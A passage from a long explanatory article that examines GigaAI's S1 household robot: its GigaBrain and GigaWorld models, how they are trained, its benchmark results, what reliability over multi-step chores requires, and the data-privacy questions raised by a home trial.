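| 5. Open the door | Where the handle is and which way the door swings | The gripper slips off the handle |
| 6. Put the plate inside | How much room there is on each side | The plate hits the frame |
| 7. Let go and withdraw the arm | Whether the plate is standing flat | The gripper drags the plate back out |
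| 8. Close the door | Whether the latch has caught | The oven will not start |
| 9. Set the time and start | Which button or dial to use | It sets the wrong time |
| 10. Wait | When the heating has finished | It opens the door too early |
| 11. Take the plate out | Where the plate is now, if it sat on a turntable | It misses the rim |
| 12. Carry it to the table | Where there is free space | It puts the plate on top of something |

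GigaAI's newest published model, described in *GigaBrain-0.7* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2026), shows how software can manage a sequence like this by dividing the work among three systems. System 2 takes the camera image and the whole instruction, writes a short description of the scene and names the next small task. In the paper's example, "hang the item on the hanger" becomes "pick up the red hat". For the chicken wings, the first small task might be "pick up the plate". System 3, a world model, generates a short video of the next few moments and passes on the last frame as a picture of what the scene should look like once the robot has made progress. System 1 combines the outputs of the other two systems with the current images to produce the movement.

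According to Hugging Face's online demonstration, *GigaBrain-0.7 · 3.5B vision-language-action model*, the model takes three camera views, an instruction and the robot's current joint angles, and predicts the next 50 positions of two arms, about 1.7 seconds of motion. Each position consists of 14 numbers, which for this kind of robot represent six joints and a gripper on each arm. At that rate, eight minutes of work would take nearly 300 predictions. The demonstration is set up for a robot with a fixed base, whereas the S1 also has to drive.

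It is unclear how the S1 combines driving with arm movements. The training data for GigaBrain-0.7 include the speed of a robot's base and its joint positions, so one network could in principle control both. But GigaAI's papers do not list a stored map as an input to these networks. The S1 therefore probably uses a separate navigation program to reach the kitchen, then switches to the network once the food is in view.

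Opening a microwave door shows why short bursts help. The handle travels in an arc around the hinge, so on a door 40 centimetres wide it moves about 63 centimetres during a quarter turn, constantly changing direction. An arm that pulled straight back would strain the door or lose its grip. With new images every second or two, the robot can correct its path, and it can roll backwards if the door needs more room.

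Waiting for a microwave is hard for a robot because the closed door looks much the same before and after heating. To handle this ambiguity, GigaBrain-0.7 combines the current image with a short history of earlier ones. In a test that Ye and colleagues illustrate with photographs, a robot without this history kept repeating the same action when the scene looked familiar, while a robot with it moved on to the next stage. But a robot still can't tell from a few recent frames that two minutes have passed. The S1 could use a software timer, read the display or listen for the beep, but GigaAI has not said which.

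### Interruptions and mistakes

Ye Yun says the S1 keeps working until it finishes the task, even when somebody deliberately disrupts it. The published method makes this plausible for small disturbances. If a person slides a plate aside as the robot reaches for it, the next images show the plate's new position and the robot adjusts its next burst of movement to match, whereas a robot replaying a fixed recording would miss the plate.

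Ye and colleagues also show that the world model can detect a mistake. In one example, a box lid falls while a robot is handling it. The model's estimate of progress drops sharply, then rises again once the robot recovers the lid. During normal operation, however, the developers set GigaBrain-0.7's progress signal to "improving", which steers the network towards the kinds of movement that went well in training. The model does not compare several possible movements and choose the one with the best estimate. It can probably recover from a dropped chicken wing only if its training included something similar. GigaAI has not explained how the S1 determines that a chore is finished, or when it stops trying and asks for help.

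The paper's tests suggest that the robot does much better at chores it has been trained to do. The team first tried GigaBrain-0.7 on the Maker H01, the company's industrial robot, without training it for the particular task. It succeeded in an average of 58.3 per cent of attempts across three familiar kinds of task, but only 13.3 per cent across three unfamiliar ones, which included heating something in a microwave. After the team trained it on demonstrations of specific tasks, it succeeded at food preparation and heating 85 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for π0.5, a model from the American company Physical Intelligence, after the same kind of training. The microwave and food tests were not identical, so the rise from 13.3 to 85 per cent is only a rough guide to the effect of training.

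The S1 had practised every step of heating food many times, so the June demonstration is better evidence that it can perform a practised skill than that it can work out a new chore from a spoken request. Zhu told Shen and Du that the S1 does not complete "pre-written scripts", which is probably right in the sense that no programmer wrote out each movement.

### How GigaBrain-0 produces a movement

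The basic design goes back to a 2025 model, which *GigaBrain-0* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes in more detail. It is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs robot movements. The images can include depth, the distance to each point in the picture, which helps when a gripper has to close on the rim of a plate. During training, the team sometimes removed the depth data so that the model would also work with ordinary cameras.

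Before the robot moves, the model produces an intermediate plan with three parts: a sentence naming the next goal, a path for the gripper drawn as ten points on the camera image, and a rough version of the movement written as codes. The network generates these codes one after another, as a language model generates words. A second network then produces the precise movement, called an action chunk.

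The team trained all of this together by minimizing a single measure of error:

$$
\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D},\tau,\epsilon}\Big[-\sum_{j=1}^{n-1}M_{\mathrm{CoT},j}\log p_\theta(x_{j+1}\mid x_{1:j})+\big\|\epsilon-a_{\mathrm{chunk}}-f_\theta(a_{\mathrm{chunk}}^{\tau,\epsilon})\big\|^2+\lambda\big\|\mathrm{GRU}(\hat{\mathbf{t}}_{1:10})-\mathbf{t}_{1:10}\big\|^2\Big]
$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the total error, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the team averaged it over the training data $\mathcal{D}$ and random values of $\tau$ and $\epsilon$. The three terms inside the brackets cover the written plan, the movement and the path.

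The first term scores the sentence and the codes. Here $x_1$ to $x_n$ are the sequence of words and codes, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct next item. The penalty is about 0.1 if that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 if it is 0.1. The switch $M_{\mathrm{CoT},j}$ is 1 for items that belong to the plan and 0 for everything else, so the network gets no penalty for failing to predict, for example, the user's request.

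The second term trains the action network, $f_\theta$, to produce movements. The team mixed a recorded movement, $a_{\mathrm{chunk}}$, with random noise, $\epsilon$, to get $a_{\mathrm{chunk}}^{\tau,\epsilon}=\tau a_{\mathrm{chunk}}+(1-\tau)\epsilon$, where $\tau$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the real movement remains. The network receives this mixture and learns to predict the difference between the noise and the real movement.

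Suppose one joint should turn 10 degrees, the noise is −6 and $\tau$ is 0.25. The mixture is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × (−6) = −2, and the correct prediction is the noise minus the movement, −6 − 10 = −16. Subtracting three quarters of that prediction from the mixture gives back the 10 degrees. In use, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in small steps until a movement remains. This method, called flow matching, suits tasks with more than one good solution. If a glass stands in front of the plate, an arm can go round it on the left or the right, but if the network had learned to output the average of those movements, the arm would hit the glass.

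The last term compares the predicted gripper path, $\hat{\mathbf{t}}_{1:10}$, with the ten points of the recorded one, $\mathbf{t}_{1:10}$. GRU is a small network that converts the model's output into positions on the image, and $\lambda$, which the team set to 1, controls how much this comparison counts.

Training one network on both language and movement can damage its language ability. The team therefore prevented movement errors from changing the language part of GigaBrain-0 during training. In version 0.7, the team let a fraction of the error signal through so that the part that interprets the scene could also adapt to physical work.

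### Synthetic practice from GigaWorld-0

A robot that has seen only one kitchen may fail in another because the counter is a different colour. Recording every chore in thousands of kitchens would be very expensive, so GigaAI also uses a world model to produce extra training examples. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GigaWorld-0*, describe several ways of doing this:

- **New appearances.** The model takes a real recording and changes the colours, materials and lighting while the objects and the robot move as before. The original joint movements therefore still match the new video. For GigaBrain-0 the company made about ten versions of each clip.
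- **New viewpoints.** The model redraws the scene from another camera position, and the software recalculates the arm's movements so that the gripper still arrives at the same place.
- **People turned into robots.** Software removes the hands from a first-person video, works out how a robot arm could follow the same path, and draws the arm in their place.
- **New actions.** From one photograph and a written instruction, the model generates a video of a robot doing the task. A second network then estimates the joint movements from the pictures.
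- **Three-dimensional scenes.** The system builds a virtual room with objects that have weight and friction, in which a simulated robot can practise.

Some of the generated videos contain impossible events, such as objects that change shape. Another program scores each video for consistency and physical plausibility, and the company discards the worst.

The *GigaWorld-0* paper leaves detailed measurements on real robots to the *GigaBrain-0* paper, which reports three experiments. Each began with only 50 real demonstrations recorded under narrow conditions, and the researchers varied how often training used synthetic examples instead.

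| What changed in the test | Real demonstrations | Test on a real robot | Result with synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and texture of clothes to fold | 50, all with white garments | 10 garments, five attempts each | Nearly 70% success at a 50% synthetic share; above 80% at 75% and 90% |
| Position of dishes to clear | 50, with one arrangement | 10 arrangements, five attempts each | Above 90% at a 75% synthetic share |
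| Camera position while clearing dishes | 50, from one viewpoint | 9 viewpoints, five attempts each | Above 80% at a 90% synthetic share |

All three models performed poorly in the new conditions when trained on real demonstrations alone. Adding synthetic data produced large gains in tests on physical robots, which is good evidence that it can help with changes in appearance and layout. With about 50 attempts per setting, a measured success rate of 80 per cent could easily be ten points too high or too low. The *GigaWorld-0* abstract claims improvement "without any real-world interaction during training", but all three experiments also used real demonstrations.

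The experiments also did not compare the synthetic examples with an equal number of new real ones. That comparison would matter for a home robot because video captures colour and shape much better than touch. Generated clips can show a microwave in a hundred kitchens, but they may not convey how hard a sticky door is to pull open or how a wet plate slips.

### Five layers of training data

GigaAI describes its data as a pyramid, with plentiful material at the bottom and scarce material at the top. 智东西 lists the five layers as internet video, recordings of people, world-model output, simulation and real-robot recordings. BestHub's *How Data and Algorithms Enable Embodied Intelligence Scaling* names YouTube and Panda-70M, a public collection of video clips, as sources for the lowest layer. The last column of the table below shows how many hours of each kind, after cleaning, Ye and colleagues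 used to train GigaBrain-0.7.

| Layer, from the bottom | What it adds | GigaAI's source | Hours in GigaBrain-0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet video | How objects look and move in general | Public video | Not listed as a separate category |
| Recordings of people | How hands do real tasks | The handheld U-01 and the first-person camera E-01, plus public data | 11,114 |
| World-model output | More varied versions of recorded scenes | GigaWorld | 4,153 |
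| Simulation | Situations that are rare or risky to stage | Virtual robots and rooms | 1,454 |
| Real-robot recordings | Exact movements and their physical results | Company robots and public data | 20,536 |

Real robots supplied 55 per cent of the 37,257 hours, so the proportions do not look like a pyramid. This is partly because a robot policy needs examples that pair images with movements, which ordinary internet video lacks. Broader knowledge of images came from about 272 million samples that pair pictures with text, and from networks that other developers had already trained.

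The top layer is scarce because an hour of data takes an hour of a robot's time, usually with a trained person controlling it. With the handheld U-01, a person can do a chore and record the motion of a gripper without a robot present. The company must then convert the motion for a robot's arms and check that the robot could perform it.

Varied training data is also hard to get. In the GigaBrain-0 paper, Ye and colleagues write that most robots record the same few scenes. Their own 1,182 hours of recordings covered 14 kinds of place, including private residences and flats, within 3,100 square metres. The mock shops, workplaces and homes at the Hubei Humanoid Robot Innovation Center also cover 3,100 square metres. If it is the same site, many of the "homes" in the early data were probably training rooms where nobody lived, and recordings from occupied flats would add variety the company badly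 needs.

The S1 does not appear under its own name among the 16 robot types in the GigaBrain-0.7 data, although 智东西 lists it as one of the company's sources of training data. S1 recordings may have arrived too late for the August paper, or the company may have listed them under another name. The H01 and the Maker M01, a low-cost machine for recording demonstrations, account for 64 per cent of the real-robot frames. GigaAI expected to have a million hours of recordings, made with and without real robots, by the end of 2026. The cleaned data in the August paper amounts to less than 4 per cent of that, though the company may hold much more raw data.

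### Learning from experience

Demonstrations mostly show a task going well, so a robot that makes a small mistake can end up in a situation it has never seen. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GigaBrain-0.5M*, tried to solve this by letting robots attempt tasks and learn from the results. Their method, called RAMP, has four stages:

1. The team trains a world model on about 4,000 hours of real-robot data to predict both what the scene will look like next and how close the robot is to finishing.
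2. It trains the robot's policy, the network that chooses movements, to use those predictions.
3. The robot attempts the task, and a person takes over when it gets into trouble.
4. The team trains both models again on the attempts and the corrections, then repeats the cycle.

To judge progress, the method gives a reward of −1 for every moment before the end of an attempt, 0 for a successful finish and a large penalty for a failure. A robot therefore scores best by finishing quickly without failing. The method then works out whether a group of movements went better than expected:

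$$
A_t=\big(r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\dots+\gamma^{n-1}r_{t+n-1}\big)+\gamma^{n}v_{t+n}-v_t
$$

$A_t$ is called the advantage of the movements that begin at moment $t$. The $r$ terms are the rewards over the next $n$ moments, and $v_t$ and $v_{t+n}$ are the world model's estimates, at the start and end of that period, of the total reward still to come. $\gamma$ is a number that can make later rewards count for less.

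If $\gamma$ is 1 and the world model predicts that a shirt will take another 100 moments to fold, $v_t$ is −100. If twelve moments later it predicts only 80 more, the advantage is −12 − 80 + 100 = 8, so the robot has saved eight moments. If the shirt had slipped and 95 moments still remained, the advantage would be −7. The method turns the advantage into a yes-or-no label, and the policy learns what both good and bad movements look like. When the robot is doing chores, the label is always set to "yes".

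The team tested RAMP on folding laundry, packing boxes and making espresso. It compared the full system with the same base model after ordinary training and with two other ways of learning from experience. The strongest comparison was with RECAP, a method from Physical Intelligence that uses the yes-or-no label but no picture of the future. RAMP was almost perfect on all three tasks and beat RECAP by about 30 percentage points on box packing and espresso. The abstract also includes laundry in the 30-point gain, but the results section reports that gain only for box packing and espresso.

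GigaAI built its own version of RECAP on the same base model, so the comparison isolates the benefit of predicting future scenes fairly well. It does not show how GigaAI's robot would do against Physical Intelligence's own system. A separate experiment is more relevant to housework, because a home robot has to learn many chores without getting worse at the old ones. In that experiment, one policy learned four tasks together, and the benefit of the world model grew during training, reaching about 30 points on box packing.

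GigaBrain-0.7 took the idea further, raising average success on four tasks from 30 per cent after demonstrations to 57.5 per cent after learning from stored attempts, and to 100 per cent after further attempts with human correction. The tasks were packing a gift box, fitting a bearing, installing a mechanical link and threading a cable tie, so the results mainly concern precise assembly. The team typically made 10 to 20 attempts per test. Even 20 successes out of 20 would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 14 per cent, high enough for a family to notice within days.

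GigaWorld-Policy, another model from the company, learns to predict future video and robot movements together, but it can save time by not generating the video when it controls a robot. 智东西 reports that it trains and runs ten times faster and succeeds about 30 percentage points more often, but doesn't say which model it was compared with.

### What GigaAI has not explained

GigaBrain-1, which GigaAI planned to release in the third quarter of 2026, does not seem to have appeared. No paper about it was known by early December, and GigaBrain-0.7 was still the newest published model. GigaAI could be using an unannounced version, but it had good reason to publicize a model it had promised to investors. The company has put a version of 0.7 online, *GigaBrain 0.7 3.5B Base*, so outsiders can examine that model, though they cannot test it on an S1.

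Zhu has said only that the S1 uses the company's own foundation model. Shang Dengke, the S1's project manager, co-wrote the GigaBrain-0.7 paper, which suggests a close connection between the two projects. But the paper came out more than two months after the June demonstration, so the robot shown there probably ran an earlier or unfinished version of the model. The S1s in the Optics Valley apartments may have received an update since.

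GigaAI has shown that a small model can run on a robot. GigaBrain-0-Small has 402 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and produced a movement in 0.13 seconds on an Nvidia computer designed for robots. π0, an earlier Physical Intelligence model with 3.2 billion parameters, took 1.28 seconds on the same computer. Both models cleared a table 80 per cent of the time. GigaBrain-0.7 is much larger, with 3.5 billion parameters in System 1 and five billion in its world model. The S1 might run a small model itself, send images to a more powerful computer elsewhere, or do some of each. This choice determines whether the robot still works when the internet connection fails and whether images have to leave the home.

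Ye Yun's claim that the S1 becomes smarter with use could mean that each robot remembers where its family keeps the plates, that it retrains its own network at home, or that GigaAI gathers recordings from many robots and sends out improved software. The last is closest to the published research, in which engineers collect attempts, add human corrections and train the model again. It also fits Ye's statement that the company will use data from the trial for "iterative upgrades". If so, a robot that drops a plate may not get better at handling plates until someone has demonstrated what it should have done and the next update arrives.

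## How well does it do the chores?

The S1 can heat food, clear a table and fold clothes in a flat where it has practised, but GigaAI has not published how often it succeeds. There are no known measurements of how well it works in a home that is new to it. The public evidence is a promotional video, a press demonstration in June, laboratory tests of the company's software on other robots, and two results on benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models.

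### The video and the demonstration

In the promotional video, as China Daily describes it, the S1 robot makes the bed, warms bread, stir-fries tomatoes and eggs, and pours milk. Once the family has left, it loads the washing machine, tidies the bathroom, cleans the toilet and wipes its hands with wet wipes. Later it hangs out and folds the laundry, feeds the fish and waters the plants.

There is no evidence that GigaAI filmed scenes repeatedly until they worked, sped up the footage or had somebody steer the robot remotely, but viewers cannot rule it out. China News Service reported that the team was still teaching the robot to feed the fish in June, so the video probably includes at least one chore that the S1 could not yet do reliably.

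The demonstration on 5 June is better evidence because a journalist gave the command and timed the robots. According to Shen and Du, one of the two S1s in the flat served the food, cleared the table and loaded the dishwasher, while the other took clothes out of a dryer, folded them and put them in a wardrobe.

China News Service names four of the seven tasks that the robot is said to complete on its own: heating food, washing dishes, folding clothes and cleaning tables. "Washing dishes" probably means loading the dishwasher, which is much easier than scrubbing a greasy pan. The company says the robot works alone. A visitor can see that nobody touches it, but not whether an operator in another room is helping.

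| Chore | Promotional video | June demonstration | Chores listed by 房 and colleagues in July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heating food | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| Stir-frying | Yes | No | Not listed |
| Clearing the table and handling dishes | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes |
| Folding clothes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loading the washing machine, hanging out laundry | Yes | No | Not listed |
| Making the bed | Yes | No | Not listed |
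| Cleaning the toilet | Yes | No | Not listed |
| Feeding fish | Yes | No, still in training | Not listed |
| Carrying things between rooms | Not mentioned | Partly: it fetched food | Yes |

The July list in the article by 房 and colleagues describes what the S1 could already do in the Optics Valley apartments. The list most likely came from GigaAI, which also supplied the photograph. Its tasks are less ambitious than those in the video, with no cooking, bed-making or toilet cleaning.

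Even for the chores the press saw, one success is weak evidence of reliability, because a robot that fails half the time still has a 50% chance of passing a single demonstration. Its speed is also hard to judge, because the eight minutes include an unknown amount of microwave time. A person might need three or four minutes for the same job.

### Why a practised flat is an easy test

The robots had trained in the model apartment for up to a month, presumably with the microwave handle always on the same side, at the same height and in similar light. A neural network trained there might learn to find the handle, or it might learn to reach for a certain spot whenever the kitchen looks a certain way. Either habit would open the door in that apartment, so people watching a demonstration there can't tell which one the network learned. Only the first would work in a kitchen where the door opens the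 other way.

Researchers deal with this by testing a robot in places they left out of its training. For the S1, that would mean flats it had never entered, with the family's own crockery and no engineer arranging the counter. 房 and colleagues similarly write of the Optics Valley test that there is still a long way to go from completing several tasks in one community to suiting thousands of households.

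A robot's success rate can also depend on who places the objects. For *RoboChallenge*, Yakefu, Xie and colleagues (2025) built a public test of robot software on real arms. They found that the measured success rate could range from 0 to 100 per cent with the same task, model and props. When a model's own developers placed the objects, they learned from earlier attempts which positions worked and kept using them, which raised the score. GigaAI's staff had weeks to learn where a plate of chicken wings should stand, and they could have favoured a good spot without meaning to.

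Heating food took at least 10,000 training runs, because it has more than ten steps and each step took over a thousand runs. If a run takes one minute, that is about 167 hours for one chore. Seven chores of similar size would take nearly 1,200 hours, and two robots would each have had to practise more than 19 hours a day to finish in a month. Much of the practice therefore probably took place elsewhere or in simulation, or several chores shared the same steps. That would help families, since nobody can give a robot 10,000 practice runs in every new kitchen. It is still unclear how much extra training the S1 needed in that flat before it could perform for visitors.

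### Laboratory results

GigaAI has published success rates for its software on other robots. In an early comparison by Ye and colleagues, the version of GigaBrain-0.7 that the company went on to develop cleared a desk in 50 per cent of attempts, picked fruit in 88 per cent and folded a shirt in 30 per cent. Two versions built on other language models failed every attempt to fold the shirt.

A later experiment in the same paper had much better results with laundry. After training for the specific task, a pair of table-mounted arms folded clothes successfully every time, with or without help from the world model. With that help, the average time fell from 107 to 75 seconds and the average quality score rose from 68.3 to 88.3 per cent. The two experiments are not directly comparable, but together they show that a robot described as able to fold clothes may fail most of the time or almost never.

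The paper's tests on the similar-looking Maker H01 are more relevant to the S1. With the full system, the H01 sorted cubes in 55 per cent of attempts, compared with 40 per cent without the world model. The tests involved few attempts, so small differences between these figures mean very little. Five successes in ten attempts, for example, would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19 to 81 per cent.

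### The RoboChallenge score

In June, 智东西 reported that GigaBrain-0 had come first in RoboChallenge with a success rate of 67 per cent, nearly ten points ahead of Physical Intelligence's π0.5.

RoboChallenge consists of 30 tasks on or around a table. Teams train their models on up to 1,000 demonstrations of each task, then control real robot arms in the organizers' laboratory over the internet. Before every attempt, a tester overlays the first image of a recorded demonstration on the live camera picture and moves the objects until the two match. The organizers keep these recordings out of the training data. Matching the starting positions makes the comparison between models fairer, but the test measures how well a model performs a thoroughly practised task in a familiar setting. The robots do not drive through a flat or look for anything in another room.

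The reported figures are also hard to reconcile. Yakefu and colleagues measured a success rate of 42.67 per cent for π0.5, so a model ten points ahead of it would score about 53 per cent, not 67. The organizers also award a progress score for partly finished tasks. In their drawer example, a robot earns two points out of ten for reaching the drawer and three for turning its gripper towards the handle, so it can score five without opening the drawer. π0.5 had a progress score of 61.84. 智东西 may have combined GigaBrain-0's progress score with its lead in success rate, or compared it with a later π0.5 entry.

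It is also unclear how many models GigaAI used. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) says that RoboChallenge has a specialist track, with a separate model for each of the 30 tasks, and a generalist track, with one model for all the tasks on each type of robot. A household robot is closer to the generalist track. In the organizers' first results, the main π0.5 entry reached 42.67 per cent and a generalist version reached 17.67 per cent, although different people trained them. Wang and colleagues write that they trained GigaBrain-0.5 further on the 30 tasks, and 智东西 does not name the track.

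Teams run their models on their own computers, so the organizers cannot check which model is in use or whether a person is helping. Yakefu and colleagues acknowledge this and encourage teams to publish their code. There is no reason to suspect GigaAI of cheating. No RoboChallenge ranking after June is known, so the company's first place that month does not establish where it stands now.

### The RoboCasa365 ranking

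GigaAI's other first place came from a different model, GigaWorld-Policy. 智东西 reported in June that the model led the RoboCasa365 ranking, but the outlet did not give a score.

RoboCasa365 is closer to housework because the robot, an arm on a wheeled base, has to move around a kitchen and use its appliances, but the kitchen is a computer simulation. *RoboCasa365* (Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2026) provides 2,500 virtual kitchens for training, with floor plans based on American homes for sale. The ranking uses 50 tasks, of which 18 need a single skill, such as opening a door or turning a knob, and 32 combine several. Half of those 32 tasks do not appear in the main training data.

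In the first results, performance fell quickly as tasks became longer and less familiar. Nvidia's GR00T N1.5, the best of the four models that Nasiriany and colleagues tested, succeeded in 43 per cent of attempts at single-skill tasks, 9.6 per cent at familiar multi-step tasks and 4.4 per cent at new ones. Its average was 20 per cent, against 16.9 per cent for π0.5. GigaWorld-Policy beat both models, which was therefore a real achievement, but a model could beat them and still fail in most attempts.

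GigaAI had lost first place by October. *HexaShell* (Gao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reported a success rate of 85.6 per cent, the highest in the public ranking. The next entry it shows, Awomo-0.5I, had 64.4 per cent, and the other leading entries had between 58 and 63 per cent. None has the name of a GigaAI model, though teams sometimes enter under pseudonyms, as the Qwen team did on RoboChallenge.

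Unlike GigaAI's models, HexaShell uses a general-purpose AI model, GPT-6-Astra, to write short programs that move the robot, with about a page of written advice for each task. Without the advice, it succeeded 59.3 per cent of the time. Gao and colleagues ran fewer attempts than the official rules require, but they also tested the system on real two-armed robots, which completed 76 of 90 attempts. The simulation pauses while the model is processing, so a high score does not mean that a robot would be fast enough for household use.

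### Twelve steps in a row

Long chores are difficult because a single mistake can spoil everything that follows. Suppose heating food takes 12 steps, each step succeeds with probability $p$, and the robot never corrects an error. The whole chore then succeeds with probability $p^{12}$, which is 89 per cent if $p$ is 99 per cent, 54 per cent if $p$ is 95 per cent, and 28 per cent if $p$ is 90 per cent.

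The result improves greatly if the robot notices failures and tries again. Let $d$ be the chance that it notices a failed step and is still able to repeat it. With one retry per step, the probability of finishing the chore becomes

$$
P=\big[p+(1-p)\,d\,p\big]^{12}
$$

The first term in the brackets is success on the first attempt, and the second is a failure that the robot detects and corrects.

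| Success per step | No correction | Half of failures noticed, one retry | All failures noticed, one retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 89% | 94% | 99.9% |
| 95% | 54% | 73% | 97% |
| 90% | 28% | 51% | 89% |

A robot that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time and catches every mistake does as well as one that is right 99 per cent of the time and catches none. Detecting errors therefore improves results as much as a considerable gain in dexterity, which helps to explain why GigaAI trains its models on failed attempts and human corrections.

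The calculation overstates how much retries help. A robot can try again after a door handle slips out of its gripper, but not after breaking a plate. If the handle is too thin for the gripper, the second attempt will probably fail too. Steps also affect one another, so a plate the robot puts down badly in step six may cause trouble in step eleven.

Measurements on real robots show a similar decline. *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026) presents a method for tracking how far robots get through a task. In its tests, π0.5 completed a quarter of the task in 85 per cent of trials, half in 61 per cent, three quarters in 39 per cent and all of it in 17 per cent. If every quarter had been as easy as the first, it would have finished the task in about 53 per cent of trials, so the later stages were harder or exposed earlier mistakes. A video that stops halfway through a chore would make such a robot look far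 more capable than it is.

Households also need robots to be much more reliable than most laboratory scores suggest they are. GigaBrain-0.7 succeeded 85 per cent of the time on food preparation and heating. At that rate, a family that asked for ten chores a day would see one or two failures daily. To fail only once a week, a robot doing 12-step chores would have to complete 99.88 per cent of its steps, after any retries, which allows about one uncorrected error in 830 steps.

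### What the S2 is meant to fix

The company acknowledges the S1's limits most clearly in its plans for the next model, the SeeLight S2. Zhu Zheng gave China News Service four targets for it.

| Planned change | Likely limit of the S1 | What is still unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Chassis volume down 60% | Too bulky for narrow passages and small flats | Whether the base becomes narrower, lower or both |
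| Battery life up 70% | Eight hours may not cover a full day | Whether the new figure, about 13.6 hours, includes heavy work |
| Working range up 40% | Arms too short for some jobs | Whether this means distance or the volume of space within reach |
| Work at heights up to 2.2 m | High shelves and the tops of windows out of reach | How much weight the robot could lift there |

The percentages are less precise than they sound. A 60 per cent cut in volume would reduce the chassis's width and depth by about 37 per cent if its height stayed the same, but by only 26 per cent if it shrank evenly. The 40 per cent figure could mean a longer reach, which would be a large change, or more space within reach, which could come from arms about 12 per cent longer.

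Some of the targets also conflict. A robot that reaches further from a smaller base tips over more easily unless the designers put more weight low down or limit what it lifts.

Zhu told Shen and Du that the S2 would suit compact kitchens and bathrooms better, so the video's bathroom scenes may have needed a fairly large bathroom. Zhu also promised improved algorithms but gave no target for speed or success rate. The published changes would let the robot work in more rooms but would not necessarily make it better at the chores.

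### What the trial would need to measure

Wuhan residents interviewed by China News Service cared most about whether a home robot would be useful and worth its price. One said it should improve people's lives and not be a passing novelty. Four measures from the free household trial would largely show whether the robots meet these expectations.

| Measure | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Chores finished unaided per day | Requests that the robot completes to the family's satisfaction without anyone touching it, repeating the request or steering it remotely. The number of requests belongs beside it |
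| Human interventions per hour | Every time a relative, engineer or remote operator steps in, divided by the hours the robot spends working |
| Time against a person | Minutes from the request to the finished chore, divided by the time a member of the same household needs |
| Breakages | Damaged objects, marked furniture and spills per 1,000 chores attempted |

GigaAI would have to count remote help separately, because a family may not notice it. A robot could seem to the family to finish nine chores a day unaided while an operator in an office helped with every one.

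Slowness matters less if the family can do something else while the robot works, so the trial should also record how much of people's own time the robot saves. Suppose a family requests ten chores a day that would each take a person six minutes, and spends ten minutes a day clearing the floor for the robot. Each failure takes two minutes to sort out, and then somebody does the chore by hand. If the robot completes seven chores, the family saves 42 minutes but spends 16 clearing the floor and dealing with failures, for a net saving of 26 minutes. If it completes three, the family saves 18 minutes but spends 24, for a net loss of six minutes.

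Measuring the breakage rate requires a large sample. If a robot breaks nothing in 100 chores, its true rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, or about two breakages a week at ten chores a day. The company would also need to publish results for each home, since an average wouldn't show whether the robots worked well in 80 flats and hardly at all in 20. Separate figures for the first and third months would test the claim that the S1 gets smarter with use.

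By early December 2026, GigaAI was not known to have published any of these figures for the S1, from either the employee-housing test or the free household trial. In its 25 August statement on 中华网, the company said it wants the robot to appear steadily in people's living rooms instead of performing on a stage, but it did not say how many chores the robots in the Optics Valley apartments had attempted or finished.

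## What data do the robots gather, and what rules apply to it?

GigaAI says it will collect data from the S1's work during the free household trial, with users' informed consent. Ye Yun told China Daily that the company would use this data only for product research and optimization, including checking the robot's functions, finding faults and developing upgrades. GigaAI has not published a list of what the robots record or what data leaves the home. For the employee-housing test, the closest it comes to a statement on data is the August text on 中华网, which mentions the S1s in the Optics Valley apartments and says the company strictly follows the rules on data security and personal information.

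Ye's wording can be read broadly. Data from the robot's tasks would include video of a child eating breakfast while the S1 clears the table. It is less clear whether it includes the first scan of the flat, or whatever the microphones pick up while the robot waits for a request. "Product" is also a broad word, because GigaAI licenses its models to other robot makers and to industrial customers, as 智东西 reported. GigaAI could use a recording from a family's kitchen to help train a model that ends up in another company's robot, and still call this product research. It probably intends to do something like this, since the same article describes a "flywheel" in which data from homes and factories improves the company's models and products.

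### What the robot senses and what it keeps

A robot needs its cameras to clear a table, but it does not need to save the images. It can use an image to guide one movement and discard it within seconds. Companies save images mostly to find out why something failed or to train the next model.

*π0.5* (2025), which describes Physical Intelligence's model of that name, gives an idea of the data a robot needs for housework. Its robots, like the S1, have two arms, grippers and a wheeled base. Each has four cameras, one facing forward, one facing backward and one on each wrist, and the model also receives joint positions. GigaAI has not published an equivalent list for the S1, so the last column of the table below relies on press reports and the company's research papers.

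| Data | What a home robot uses it for | What it can reveal | What is known about the S1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera images | Finding objects and guiding the grippers | Faces, medicines, letters on a desk, people undressed | GigaAI's models need them; the number of cameras is unknown |
| Depth | Judging the distance to a handle or a rim | The shape of rooms and bodies | GigaAI's models can use it; unconfirmed for the S1 |
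| Sound | Hearing requests | Conversations, and who is at home | It takes spoken requests; when the microphones are on is unknown |
| Floor map | Driving to another room | The size of the home and how the family uses it | It scans the rooms on arrival; where it stores the map is unknown |
| Joint positions | Knowing where its arms are | Little alone, but the times show when people eat or go out | GigaAI's models need them |
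| Forces | Holding a plate firmly without breaking it | Little alone | Unknown |

*汉坤具身智能数据合规与治理系列（二）* (陈, 原 and 李, 2026), an article by lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, advises robot companies to consider separately what a sensor can capture, what the current task needs, what the company must upload and what it must keep for a long time. It suggests that a robot may be able to avoid obstacles without uploading a clear picture of anyone's face, and to grasp an object from its outline and position alone. The grasping example does not fit GigaAI's models well, because they work from whole camera images. But this only justifies letting the robot use the images, and the company would need another reason to keep them.

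GigaAI has not said how long it keeps recordings, how it deletes them, or whether employees or contractors watch them. Some human review seems likely, because engineers usually look at the video to find out why a robot dropped a plate, and the company's published training methods depend on people who demonstrate tasks and correct mistakes.

It is also unknown whether anyone can control an S1 remotely (teleoperation). An engineer correcting a robot in a laboratory can stand beside it, but correcting one in a family's flat would require either visiting or seeing the room through the robot's cameras, as remote operators do in some other companies' pilots. GigaAI has announced neither arrangement for the trial.

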